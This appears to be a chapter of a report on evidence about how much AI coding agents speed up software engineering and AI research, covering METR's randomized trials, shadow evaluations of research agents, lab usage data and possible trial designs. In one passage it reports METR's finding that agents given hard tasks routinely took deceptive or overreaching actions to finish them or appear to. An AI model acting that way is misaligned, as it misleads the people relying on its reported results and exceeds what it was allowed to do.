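The closest public equivalents of a lab's infrastructure are projects such as vLLM and SGLang, which run large language models efficiently for many users at once. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* covers 33,228 pull requests merged into these two projects, from the start of each to June 2026. The second-to-last row of the table shows monthly pull requests divided by monthly contributors.

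| Monthly average | vLLM, Feb–Sept 2023 | vLLM, Jan 2025–June 2026 | SGLang, Jan–May 2024 | SGLang, Jan 2025–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests | 38 | 797 | 42 | 743 |
| People contributing them | 12 | 274 | 14 | 186 |
| Pull requests per person | 3.2 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Median lines added per pull request | 18 | 19 | 26 | 22 |

Output grew 21-fold at vLLM and 18-fold at SGLang, mostly because more people contributed. Output per person fell slightly at one project and rose by a third at the other, so someone who saw only the totals might wrongly credit AI with an enormous gain. Pull requests did not get longer, unlike those at the software firm that set out to double its number of pull requests.

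The figures don't rule out an effect from AI either. There is no comparison group, and both projects became much more popular as demand for running language models grew. AI may have brought in some of the new contributors by making a first contribution easier. About 40% of the people contributing in an average month from 2025 onwards had never contributed before. Newcomers who submit one small fix would lower the average per contributor even if the regular developers had doubled their output.

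The study also doesn't measure how much of the code AI wrote. Automated accounts submitted fewer than 0.2% of the pull requests, and the paper concludes from this that people drove the growth. But developers normally submit changes written by their agents under their own names, so this figure can't separate code they typed from code AI generated.

The study is more informative about how quickly this kind of code changes. In June 2026 alone, vLLM merged 1,156 pull requests and SGLang merged 1,413. The average developer in the 2025 trial had made 1,500 commits to a project over five years. No one can know a codebase that changes this fast the way Denicola knows jsdom, and even a regular contributor who takes a month off returns to partly unfamiliar code. If a lab's own systems change at a similar rate, its engineers have less of the familiarity that made AI unhelpful to the open-source maintainers.

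The people who know the code become scarcer relative to the work. The ratio of pull requests merged in a month to those opened averaged 0.54 at vLLM in the latest period, down from 0.69, and 0.62 at SGLang, down from 0.70. This would happen if contributors, with or without AI, produced changes faster than experienced maintainers could judge them. The shortage of people who know the code would then limit the whole project's pace, however familiarity affects the speed of the person writing a change.

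A lab could use its version control history, rather than hire dates or job titles, to measure how familiar its staff are with the code they change. For each task, it could count the person's earlier changes to the same files. Randomly assigning AI within the familiar and unfamiliar tasks would then give a separate effect estimate for each, to use in the transfer rule along with the share of time spent on each kind of code.

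## How research work differs from the tasks in the trials

How much time AI saves also depends on the kind of task, and the trials tested a narrow range. Becker and colleagues advertised for developers who had a list of fairly independent improvements to make to their project. The company experiments counted ordinary pull requests, and the fixed-task trials used small programs with tests that showed when they worked. In nearly all of this work, the programmer could say beforehand roughly what the finished code should do.

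Researchers often can't know in advance what a solution to their question will look like, or whether there is one. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took two such questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was how to build an alarm that warns when a model for tabular data has become less accurate, before anyone has the correct answers to check it against.

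A trial that measures completion time has to define when a task is finished. In the 2025 trial, that was when the project could accept the code. The 19% slowdown excludes the tasks that developers dropped, including 11 that proved too hard. In research, giving up on an idea is a normal outcome, and AI might help most by getting researchers to that decision sooner. If an agent builds a quick test that leads a researcher to abandon a bad idea after a day instead of a week, a trial that times only finished tasks won't measure the time saved.

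Research results can also be wrong without failing any test. One of the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied trained a model on text typical of a trait, such as formality, and then measured the trait by counting words typical of it. The score could rise even if the model had only picked up the vocabulary. David Africa, who co-wrote the original paper and reviewed the agent's work, called the measure potentially circular. No test of the code would have caught this, so a person had to check whether the score measured the trait, which adds to the time people spend checking AI output.

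The trials also provide little evidence about work that involves waiting for computation. The 2025 trial counted only active work, so a nine-hour training run would have added nothing to a task's time. Suppose an experiment takes two hours to write and nine to run. If AI halves the writing time, the researcher is twice as fast by the trial's measure, but she gets the result after ten hours instead of eleven, only 9% sooner. She can do other work during the run, so the saved hour is still useful, but whether it speeds up the project depends on whether she has another experiment to write and computers to run it on.

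Randomizing tasks works when people can list them in advance. A researcher's second experiment depends on the result of the first, so a list of her tasks may be obsolete within days. A trial of research would probably have to randomize whole questions, each taking weeks or months, so it would collect far fewer data points than the 246 in the 2025 trial.

### Stages of a project that the trials sampled

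Epoch AI divides lab research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. The trials concentrated on building.

| Stage of a project | What the trials sampled |
|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Nothing, since developers in the 2025 trial wrote their lists before the coin flips |
| Implementing | Most of the work in every trial |
| Debugging | Faults in ordinary software |
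| Running experiments | Compiling code and running tests, as part of other tasks |
| Interpreting results | Little beyond checking whether code worked |
| Writing up | Documentation and descriptions of code changes |

Some of the 246 tasks may have been closer to research than the table suggests, because developers could label tasks as exploration, not only as bug fixes, new features or refactors. But the task lists left out design discussions and reviews of other people's code, where developers make some of the judgments most like a researcher's.

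Of the tasks compared, debugging is the easiest to mistake for the same work in both settings. Someone fixing a bug in a library usually starts from a report of what the program does wrong, while a researcher may start from a disappointing result that could come from a bug or from a bad idea. A trial of library debugging therefore gives little information about debugging in research.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the output of coding agents used by the company's researchers into stages of research, using Epoch AI's categories. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January 2026 and had grown by August. Technical help and monitoring of runs also grew notably, while high-level planning was still a minimal share of the output. Output is a poor measure of help with planning, though, because a plan takes far fewer words than a program. An agent that points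 out a flaw in an experiment in two sentences may save more time than one that writes a thousand lines of code.

OpenAI also reports less demand for human help with debugging. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with failing experiments saw attendance decline in 2026, and one stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal support channels also fell. These records of what people did are better evidence than their opinions about AI, but there is no control group, and better infrastructure would also reduce the number of questions.

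The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. Researchers were using agents more, but OpenAI notes that they also had much more computing power than in 2025. A lab with more computing power would expect to run more experiments even without AI assistance, so this increase can't fill the gap in the table for running experiments.

### Machine-learning projects in the 2025 trial

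METR designed the trial with AI research in mind. It said in its advertisement that it wanted to know when models might greatly speed up this work, and it listed relevance to AI development as a desirable feature of a project. The team recruited in a machine-learning forum on Reddit and searched GitHub for projects with tags such as "deep-learning" and "neural-networks".

Twelve of the 16 developers let METR name their projects. Four of these worked on machine-learning libraries.

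| Library | Purpose | Tasks with AI | Tasks without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flair | Processing text | 12 | 5 |
| scikit-learn | General machine learning | 4 | 7 |
| GPT-NeoX | Training large language models | 5 | 5 |
| Transformers | Running large language models | 1 | 1 |
| All four | | 22 | 18 |

Developers known to be working on machine-learning projects completed 40 of the 246 tasks, or 16%. The four developers with anonymous projects completed another 55, so the share could be as high as 39% if all of those projects were also machine-learning projects.

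These 40 tasks are still maintenance of software that researchers use, rather than research done with it. Applicants needed at least a year of professional software engineering experience. Some may also be researchers, but the trial timed their work on the library.

The subset is too small for a separate estimate, and Becker and colleagues don't give one. The width of a confidence interval shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so 40 tasks would give an interval roughly 2.5 times as wide as the full 246, on the logarithmic scale that the trial used. If these developers were also 19% slower with AI on average, the interval would run from about 19% less time to 75% more. The real uncertainty would be greater, because one person completed more than half of the tasks with AI. A lab can learn almost nothing about how AI affects maintenance of machine-learning libraries from these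 40 tasks alone.

None of the company experiments randomized AI assistance on a research project either. Under Kirgis and colleagues' classification, most evaluations of AI on machine-learning research either score agents automatically on a fixed measure or have people review papers the agents wrote. These evaluations provide evidence of what an agent can do, but not of how much faster a researcher works with one.

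### Two research questions given to agents

Kirgis and colleagues call their method a shadow evaluation. They gave agents the central questions of unpublished papers and asked each paper's authors to grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agents couldn't have learned the answers in training or found them online, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

Each agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model credit, rented graphics processors and web access. The authors scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

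The engineering went much better. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. People stepped in to fix a fault in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable draft. In a survey before the experiment, nine collaborators expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't fix.

Both authors thought the agents' opening ideas were reasonable and close to their own early ones. The agents went wrong after the first disappointing results. The one studying personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The one building an alarm rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly based on small tests, and then wrote a paper arguing that the model's internal workings offered no advantage. Viet Nguyen, an author on the original paper, called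 this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The simpler alarm the agent proposed instead did reasonably well on artificial changes to the data. On real changes, its score for telling harmful from harmless ones fell from 0.76 to 0.60, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The agents could ask for AI reviews, which raised many of the faults that the authors later found. The self-reviews never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims in response, but neither started again with a new approach. Both finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

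Better software for running the agent might have changed this, so the team repeated the alarm question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. That agent did better in that it found a real dataset to test on, but it spent its credit in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, leaving little for larger experiments. It also made no novel contribution.

These agents worked alone, so the experiment doesn't measure uplift, but it does suggest where a researcher using them would save time. In the formula from the previous section, $q$ is the chance that a person discards the AI's work and does the task by hand. For the engineering, $q$ was close to zero. For the whole project it was one in both cases, and reading the result closely enough to reject it takes an expert days. A researcher might therefore save a lot of time by delegating the engineering and keeping the decisions, but would lose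 time by delegating everything. A supervisor might also have saved these projects by insisting on real data on the first day, but nobody tested that.

Top conferences can also reject useful work. Nguyen wrote that the internal signals the agent tried don't work in his experience either, and that its paper confirms this. At a lab, a colleague who ruled out six approaches in 14 hours would have been useful, even without a publishable paper. The other agent found that training a model to adopt the style of a misaligned AI did not make it misbehave more broadly, which Africa considered significant.

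The experiment has other weaknesses. It covers only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't report failure, which may have pushed them towards negative results. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. They also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had limited its abilities on frontier AI research. The reviews describe basic faults, so these weaknesses don't cast doubt on the two rejections, but they leave open how often agents would fail on other or less ambitious questions.

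### Research tasks at OpenAI

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction and can do "well-defined research tasks", including some that would take a skilled researcher days. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Much of what the agents failed at in the shadow evaluations was not well-defined, so OpenAI's claim does not cover it.

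To measure progress, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks its researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Over the six months to July, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. These tasks are two to four times as long as the average task in the 2025 trial.

An intervention can be a one-sentence correction or an hour of repairs, and OpenAI's figure doesn't separate the two. If a researcher spends 15 minutes correcting an agent on a task that would have taken her six hours, she still saves most of that time. But she can't leave the agent alone, which limits how many she can supervise at once.

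The success rates probably don't represent research as a whole. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine, and those tasks are more likely to be open-ended. Researchers also choose what to delegate, so the sample leans towards work they expect agents to do well. And OpenAI counts anyone in its research organization as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

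OpenAI reports that success rates generally increased between January and July across several levels of difficulty. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), reads the results on real research tasks as flat. The two descriptions are partly compatible, because success rates could rise in general while barely changing for some groups of tasks. A flat success rate also wouldn't mean that agents had stopped improving, since researchers may hand over harder work as agents get better. Grouping tasks by length only partly corrects for this, because two six-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

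### Why scored tasks show much larger gains

Anthropic has tested successive models on speeding up a piece of AI training code. The models made the code run about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This is real lab work, and the improvement in less than a year is far larger than any in the trials.

The 52 is how many times faster the code runs, however, and doesn't mean that a researcher works 52 times as fast. It also depends on how slow the code was to begin with. The earlier model cut the running time by about 67% and the later one by about 98%. The result doesn't show how long a person would have needed to make the same changes, which a measure of uplift requires.

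The task suits an agent because a computer can score every attempt. The agent changes the code, times it, keeps the change if it helps and tries again. Most attempts can fail without taking up much of anyone's time. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success, independent of the others. A computer can check 100 attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or more than 99%. A person who needs 20 minutes to check each attempt would have to check 20 on average to find a success, which takes almost seven hours.

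Unreliable checks cause a worse problem. Suppose one research idea in a hundred works, and an experiment passes all the good ideas but also 5% of the bad ones. Out of 100 ideas, about six pass, and one of those is good. Generating ideas faster doesn't improve that ratio, so an agent that proposes a thousand ideas leaves the researcher with about 60 to examine more carefully. Timing a program rarely gives false positives like these, as long as another test confirms that the program still does the same thing.

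A computer can time a short program hundreds of times, but large training runs are also too expensive for a lab to try hundreds of versions. Researchers instead test ideas on small models and then have to judge whether the results will hold at full scale.

Kirgis and colleagues list other scored tasks on which agents have beaten expert baselines, including speeding up the training of a small language model and using weaker models to train stronger ones. In their own earlier work, a similar agent built and released an iPhone app without help, a task with a much clearer endpoint than either research question.

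Labs do a lot of work that a computer can score, such as making training cheaper or raising a benchmark result, and AI may already speed this up far more than it sped up the maintenance tasks in the 2025 trial. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research and how much on improving well-specified measures. If much of it depends on improving such measures, their two rejections are weaker evidence about the pace of progress at labs. Even for this work, someone has to choose the measure and notice when a higher score no longer means a better model.

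The boundary between scored tasks and open-ended research could also move, because a reliable automatic judge of research quality would let a lab train models on both in much the same way. The shadow evaluations don't establish that AI reviewers could be such a judge. The reviewers never approved a bad paper in the agents' self-reviews, but one of the outside review tools recommended accepting early drafts. Both papers were also poor, so the experiment can't show whether any of the reviewers would have recognized a good one.

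## Newer tools, practised users and the loss of the control group

The trials also tested different kinds of AI tools. Programmers in the Copilot trials of 2022 and 2023 accepted or rejected a few suggested lines at a time. Developers in the early-2025 trial mostly asked a chat window or an agent for a change, waited, and read the result. An engineer in 2026 may give a feature to one agent and a bug to another, then go to a meeting while both work.

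| | 2022–2023 | Early 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical tool | Copilot's autocomplete | Chat and a supervised agent in Cursor | Agents such as Claude Code and Codex, sometimes several at once |
| What the AI returns | The next few lines | An answer or an edit | A whole change to the project |
| What the person does | Accepts or rejects | Prompts, waits and reviews | Plans, delegates, checks and works on something else |

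People still direct the agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it, and each prompt led to around ten actions.

Output grew with each generation of tools, but lines of code grew much more than releases. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* gives figures for supervised agents from Demirer and colleagues' study of GitHub developers: 741% more lines of code, 65% more pull requests and 20% more releases. If these figures include the earlier gain from autocomplete, as the study's totals suggest, agents that work alone then doubled lines of code but raised releases by only about 8%.

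### Longer tasks and faster people

METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It estimates a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that developers used most in the early-2025 trial, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A horizon 16 times as long does not make the user 16 times as fast, because the user still has to write the request and check the result.

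Suppose a task takes 30 minutes by hand, or 20 minutes of prompting and checking with AI. If the developer discards the AI's work 40% of the time and does the task by hand, she takes 32 minutes on average, 7% longer than without AI. If a better model cuts the discarded share to 5%, her average falls to 21.5 minutes and she is 1.4 times as fast as without AI. A model that never failed would make her only 1.5 times as fast, unless she also spent less time on prompting and checking.

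Long tasks leave more room for gains, but AI fails half its attempts at tasks as long as its time horizon. If a 16-hour task at that horizon takes three hours to specify and check, and the person has to do it herself when the AI fails, the expected time with AI is 3 + 16/2 = 11 hours. That makes her about 1.5 times as fast, or somewhat faster if she can salvage part of a failed attempt.

The kind of task matters as much as its length. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes agents completing software projects that would take experts days or weeks, in areas where progress is easy to verify, such as optimization or rewriting an existing program. Agents did much worse on work that required strategic judgment. METR also found that agents given hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them or appear to. Researchers who know this have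 to check apparent successes carefully, which takes time even when the model is very capable.

Users of recent agents still lose time in ways that Becker and colleagues described in early 2025. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers' spending on AI, sorts 67 answers about what cost people time. Wrong or poor output appears in 49% of them, tooling problems such as outages and usage limits in 24%, prompting and steering in 21%, and checking in 18%. These shares don't show how much time people lost, or whether they lost less than they would have a year earlier.

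### METR's second trial

METR started a new trial in August 2025 to test whether newer tools had changed its result, and published its findings in February 2026. METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories from 57 developers, 10 from the early-2025 trial and 47 new ones, with a median of ten years' experience. Developers again described their own tasks before a random draw decided which ones allowed AI. Some of the new developers worked on smaller and less mature projects than those in the original trial. Developers earned $50 an hour, down from $150.

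| Developers | Change in completion time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed with AI, without AI = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| 10 who returned, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, so neither estimate alone shows that AI saved time. The evidence for a change since early 2025 is stronger. If the estimates for the original and returning developers were independent, they would differ by about 2.3 standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance. But six of the original developers didn't take part again, and the ten who did may have been atypical of the group from the start.

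The returning developers appear to have gained more than the new ones, even though some of the new developers had smaller and younger projects, where one would expect AI to help more. The gap is only about one standard error, so it could easily be chance.

METR doesn't treat any of these figures as a good measure of AI's effect. It calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase in speed since early 2025, mainly because some developers and tasks never entered the trial.

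### Missing developers and missing tasks

Participants had to do about half of their submitted tasks without AI, and more developers than before refused to take part. One participant from the early-2025 trial told METR they were torn because they wanted to help but really liked using AI. If the developers who refuse are the ones AI helps most, those who remain will show a smaller gain than developers in general.

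Developers who did join could still withhold tasks from randomization, and between 30% and 50% told METR that they had withheld some because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. AI cuts completion time on such a task by 90%, but the trial can't measure that reduction if the developer never submits the task.

A few withheld tasks like this could account for most of the time AI saves. Suppose AI cut the time for submitted tasks by 4%, and that withheld tasks with a 90% saving had taken up a fifth of developers' hours before AI. By the transfer rule, the effect on all their work would be 0.8 × (−4) + 0.2 × (−90), or about −21%. This assumes that developers would have done the withheld tasks without AI. If they would have skipped a 20-hour job, the 90% saving on it counts as uplift on new tasks, not as a speedup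 of their old work.

The early-2025 trial probably had the same problem on a smaller scale. One participant, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, recalls not submitting tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The 19% slowdown may therefore slightly understate how useful AI was at the time, although a single account can't show how many others held tasks back.

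METR thinks that developers dropped out and withheld tasks mainly because they expected more from AI than they had a few months earlier, and that lower pay probably contributed. A developer who expects a task to take three extra hours without AI might do it for $150 an hour but refuse for $50. The pay fell while the tools were improving, so the trial can't show how much each mattered.

Some developers submitted tasks but didn't finish them when they were randomly assigned to work without AI. One developer completed none of their control-group tasks. As in the early-2025 trial, this could leave the control group with the easier tasks. Adjusting for developers' forecasts removes only part of the error, because developers can't forecast which tasks will turn out unusually hard.

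When agents run in the background, it is hard to measure how long a task took. Developers quoted in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) describe running several agents on several machines and having code written while they sit in meetings. Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes writing a request, works on another task for 40 minutes while the agent runs, and spends 10 minutes checking the result. If she reports an hour, she understates the benefit of AI by counting the 40 minutes she spent on the other task. Reporting 20 minutes leaves out any time she lost switching between tasks.

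METR also reports that some developers said they attempted different types of tasks with agents, ones better suited to AI. Others said that the quality of the finished work differed, for example in the number of tests or amount of documentation. Comparing completion times assumes that both groups produce the same thing.

### Why the estimate is probably too low

The missing developers and tasks are those for which people expected the largest gains, so METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound on the true effect. After talking with participants, METR also believes AI was helping developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier. Only a minority of developers and tasks seem to have dropped out, so it expects the bias from their absence to be limited for now, but to grow as people expect more from AI.

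This argument holds only if people can tell which tasks AI will speed up. Developers in the early-2025 trial were badly wrong about the average effect, but they seem to have been better at ranking tasks, since AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they had forecast the largest savings. Selecting tasks based on such forecasts would hide some real gains, though probably smaller ones than the developers expected.

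Trials may also err in the opposite direction if developers have become slower at working by hand, as Becker and colleagues worried. One developer compared doing too much "the old fashioned way" to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. This slowdown increases the measured benefit of AI. That is appropriate for a lab that wants to know how much an outage would slow its work, but it exaggerates the gain for a forecaster who wants to know how much faster research goes than it would have gone in a world without AI.

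A March 2026 reanalysis of METR's released data looked for tasks and developers with larger gains. Overall, it found that AI cut completion time by 6%. The saving was 12% on tasks that developers had expected to take at least an hour longer without AI, and 5% on the rest. When the analysis allowed the effect to vary by developer, the average saving was 7% and the largest was 25%.

The reanalysis then made a rough guess at what the complete data would have shown. It assumed that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing, and that those missing resembled the highest gainers in the sample. The steps, in rounded figures, are:

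1. Add the seven-point gap between the two groups of tasks to the overall saving of 6%, giving 13% for missing tasks. The average of 6% and 13% is 9.5%.
2. Do the same for the developer with the largest gain, giving 25% and 32%, which average 28.5%.
3. Take the midpoint of 9.5% and 28.5%, which is 19%. The reanalysis gives 20%, presumably from unrounded figures.

A 20% saving means working 1.25 times as fast. Several choices push this guess upwards. It assumes that half of all tasks are missing, but the 30% to 50% figure is the share of developers who withheld some tasks. The reanalysis uses the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a larger difference, and the 25% is the highest of many uncertain estimates. The guess could still be too low, because it assumes that no task outside the sample gained much more than the best cases inside it. A task that falls from 20 hours to 2 would break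 that assumption. The reanalysis warns that no adjustment can truly correct for data that nobody collected.

### Trials that kept a control group

METR's work from March to June 2026 included a survey, observational evidence and economic modelling of how far AI automates research and software engineering, but its summary lists no new randomized trial. Other groups have run trials with recent agents by studying people who had agreed to work without AI or had no choice about it.

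In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), five of the researchers were also the participants. Each tried to reproduce one published result from each of ten papers, using an agent (GPT-5.4 in Codex) for five papers and working by hand on the other five. The 20 papers in the study came from machine learning and the social sciences, and nobody worked on a paper they had seen during selection. Sessions without AI lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with it. The real gap was probably larger, because five of the 25 sessions by hand reached the three-hour limit and none of the sessions with the agent did.

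This is the closest any of these trials comes to research work. Labs routinely rerun other people's code, and the agents helped most with setting up the software environment and getting the code to run. But the participants were the researchers themselves, who knew what the experiment was for. Their only check on whether a reproduction was correct was the result in the paper, and new research has no such target number to reach.

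Session length may also understate how much time the agent saved. In 19 of the 25 sessions with AI, the agent did everything after the initial setup. A researcher could have spent much of that time on something else, but the trial counted the full length of the session.

The trial at an Indian IT firm kept its control group by giving employees no choice of tools. According to its registry entry, *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, the firm withdrew everyone's usual AI tools without notice, and participants learned only at login which tools they would have. The researchers randomized 6,806 people and expected about 5,000 to attend, with 849 assigned to work without AI. The entry contains no results.

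The design may understate how useful AI is, because the researchers dropped any task that the strongest model solved on its first attempt when given the written assignment. This keeps tasks where a person can add something, but it removes some of the tasks on which AI saves the most time, much as METR's developers did when they withheld tasks.

### Practice with the tools

Trials could also underestimate how much AI helps because the people in them are still learning to use it. Becker and colleagues found no clear improvement during developers' first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, and had too few developers with more experience to draw a conclusion about them. Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic, so 50 hours is two and a half weeks of average use.

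In an October 2026 study, *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, Fares and Herbold had four industrial robot programmers each spend half a day working with an AI agent and half without. The programmers repeated the exercise eight weeks later with the halves swapped. Each day included six tasks of 30 to 60 minutes. The programmers were no faster with the agent and their work was no better, except on a task that required highly repetitive code. The work they did with the agent was better on the second day, especially in following the company's programming standards.

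Practice may not be the main reason, because Fares and Herbold also redesigned the agent between the two days so that it read the programming manual automatically and engineers no longer had to select the right instructions. The company's customers don't allow cloud services, so the agent used an open-weight model running on a single graphics processor, a setup very different from the tools at a frontier lab. The study's most useful findings are about how engineers used the agent. They gave it everything, including trivial edits they could have made faster by hand, and experience with AI mattered more for success than experience with robots.

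State of AI's *Academic Research on AI-Assisted Programming Productivity* reports that in Google's 2024 trial, engineers who spent more hours a day on code gained more from AI. They may have had more practice with AI tools, known better what to ask for, or simply liked coding. Each engineer did one task once, so the trial can't separate these explanations.

Subject knowledge seems to help people succeed with agents. In Anthropic's data, 15% of sessions by people rated as novices at their task had a success confirmed by evidence such as passing tests, compared with 28% to 33% of sessions by people rated intermediate or higher. The comparison controls for the kind of work, its estimated value and the month. But a model inferred expertise from the same transcripts, partly from whether the person corrected Claude or the reverse, so a session that went well could make its user look more expert.

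This result doesn't contradict the evidence that AI slows people who know their code well, because Anthropic measures only whether a session succeeded, not how long the work would have taken by hand. The rating also concerns the task, not practice with the tool, so the data can't show whether a thousand hours of using an agent makes someone faster than a hundred hours does.

Long studies of the same people would help, but tools change while people practise. He et al. followed developers for 28 months and point out that earlier field studies observed a fixed model over a shorter period. The longer period captures the effects of learning, but also those of every model improvement along the way. A practitioner interviewed by Paskov et al. complained that people confuse how well users perform with AI now with how well they would perform after a few years of practice.

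An online experiment in *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) supports Anthropic's earlier finding that people who use AI understand their code less well. People with a coding agent completed their initial task more accurately but were no more accurate when they then had to extend the code, so a trial that stops after one task would measure only the gain. They still preferred working with the agent.

### Conditions inside a frontier lab

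Lab staff can use models that the public can't. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a risk assessment in early 2026, and found agents doing significant engineering work at these companies. Outside trials will always lag behind the tools used in the labs. METR's second trial began in August 2025 and its results appeared half a year later, when lab staff may already have been using models that no participant had tried.

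Labs also have far more computing power for agents. Participants in the Indian trial had $100 of AI credit for each half-day block, which is generous for most companies. A lab that owns its models can let staff run many agents at once, or have several attempt the same task and keep the best result. This helps most with work that a computer can score.

Lab staff probably use AI heavily every day, so they most resemble the developers who refused to join METR's trial. METR says the trial is likely missing the most active adopters of AI. This suggests that lab staff gain more on tasks that agents can do than METR's results of −4% and −18%. It doesn't show how much more, and better agents don't change the share of the week spent on work they can't do.

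### What other designs would cost a lab

METR lists six other ways to study AI's effect on productivity. Inside a lab, the main drawback of any design with a control group is the work that people don't get done without AI. If AI makes a person $S$ times as fast, each hour in the control group loses $1 - 1/S$ of the output of an hour with AI. At METR's estimate of 1.22 for returning developers, the loss is 18%. At the fourfold gain that Anthropic staff report, it is 75%. A lab that believes its staff will therefore expect a trial to lose a lot of work, although the loss would be small if the staff were wrong.

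| Design | What it would improve | Cost or weakness inside a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Short, intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay | Fewer people refuse or withhold tasks | Lost output for a few days, and too short for most research projects |
| Observational data | Nobody has to give up AI | Cheap, because labs already have the records, but without a control group |
| Questionnaires | Nobody has to give up AI | Cheap, but people must guess how long work would take without AI |
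| Fixed tasks | Developers can't withhold tasks | Staff do work that nobody needs, on tasks that may not resemble their own |
| Evaluations of agents working alone | No participants needed | Labs already run them, but they don't measure people's speed |
| Randomizing people instead of tasks | Developers can't choose tasks to suit the draw | Some staff lose AI for the whole study, and many would refuse |

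Observational studies are starting to lose their comparison group too. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026) reports a Harvard study by Chen and Stratton of more than 700 software companies, which compared each company before and after it adopted AI. After agents arrived, lines of code rose 30% and pull requests 23%, but the rate at which teams finished whole features did not change significantly. The average wait between submitting a change and merging it grew by 49%. By March 2026, 95% of the companies had adopted agents, so few without them remained for comparison.

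If a lab randomized people instead of tasks, it could compare what each group had produced after a month and would not need to log time for each task. METR warns that this design makes it harder to keep participants and needs a larger sample to detect the same effect. The control group would also not really be working without AI, because lab staff share code, and engineers in that group would still review changes that colleagues' agents had written and use tools that those agents had built.

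Short intensive experiments look like the best way to compare AI assistance with no AI at all. In a two-day experiment, a lab could ask volunteers to list small engineering tasks, agree to do all of them whether or not each is randomly assigned to allow AI, and work on one at a time. That would reduce withheld tasks, unfinished tasks and the problem of logging parallel work. But it would also stop people from running several agents at once, which may be how the most practised users gain the most.

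A lab could run a trial without banning anyone from using AI by randomizing which model people get. Paskov and colleagues list phased rollouts among the solutions that practitioners suggest, and fixed model versions as a remedy for systems that change during a study. A lab controls both its rollouts and its model versions, so it could give a new internal model to randomly chosen teams a month before the others. Few people would refuse to join, because at worst they would keep their current model.

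A trial whose control group uses the previous model would measure only the gain over that model. A lab couldn't multiply the gains from successive models to get the total effect of AI, because people take on different work after each release, and each trial would measure speed on the work they do at that time.

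## Lab researchers' own reports as evidence

Until a lab runs such a trial on its own staff, the most direct evidence about their work is employees' own accounts of how much AI speeds them up. The main reason to doubt these accounts is that developers in the 2025 trial misjudged their own speed. They forecast that AI would cut their completion time by 24%, and afterward estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Becker and colleagues measured a 19% increase, so the later estimate was off by 39 percentage points.

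Outside experts predicted the trial's result less accurately. Becker and colleagues asked 34 economics experts and 54 machine-learning experts for predictions after giving them a detailed description of the trial, including the projects and the developers' earlier experience with AI.

| Forecast change in completion time | Economics experts | Machine-learning experts |
|---|---|---|
| Most optimistic | −80% | −89% |
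| Median | −38% | −33% |
| Average | −39% | −38% |
| Least optimistic | +82% | No change |

The forecasters had some reason to be careful, because accurate answers earned up to $50, or $100 for about a third of them. But the payment rule was lenient. Someone who predicted that AI would make the developers 1.6 times as fast would still have collected about $21 of a possible $50.

Some of the machine-learning experts worked at frontier labs, and nobody in that group expected a slowdown. This is the trial's only evidence about how well lab staff judge AI's effects, because none of its subjects were lab staff, and it concerns forecasts of other people's work. The developers forecast their own work and were off by less than either group of experts, which weakly supports the idea that people closer to the work judge it better.

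### Why experience didn't correct the error

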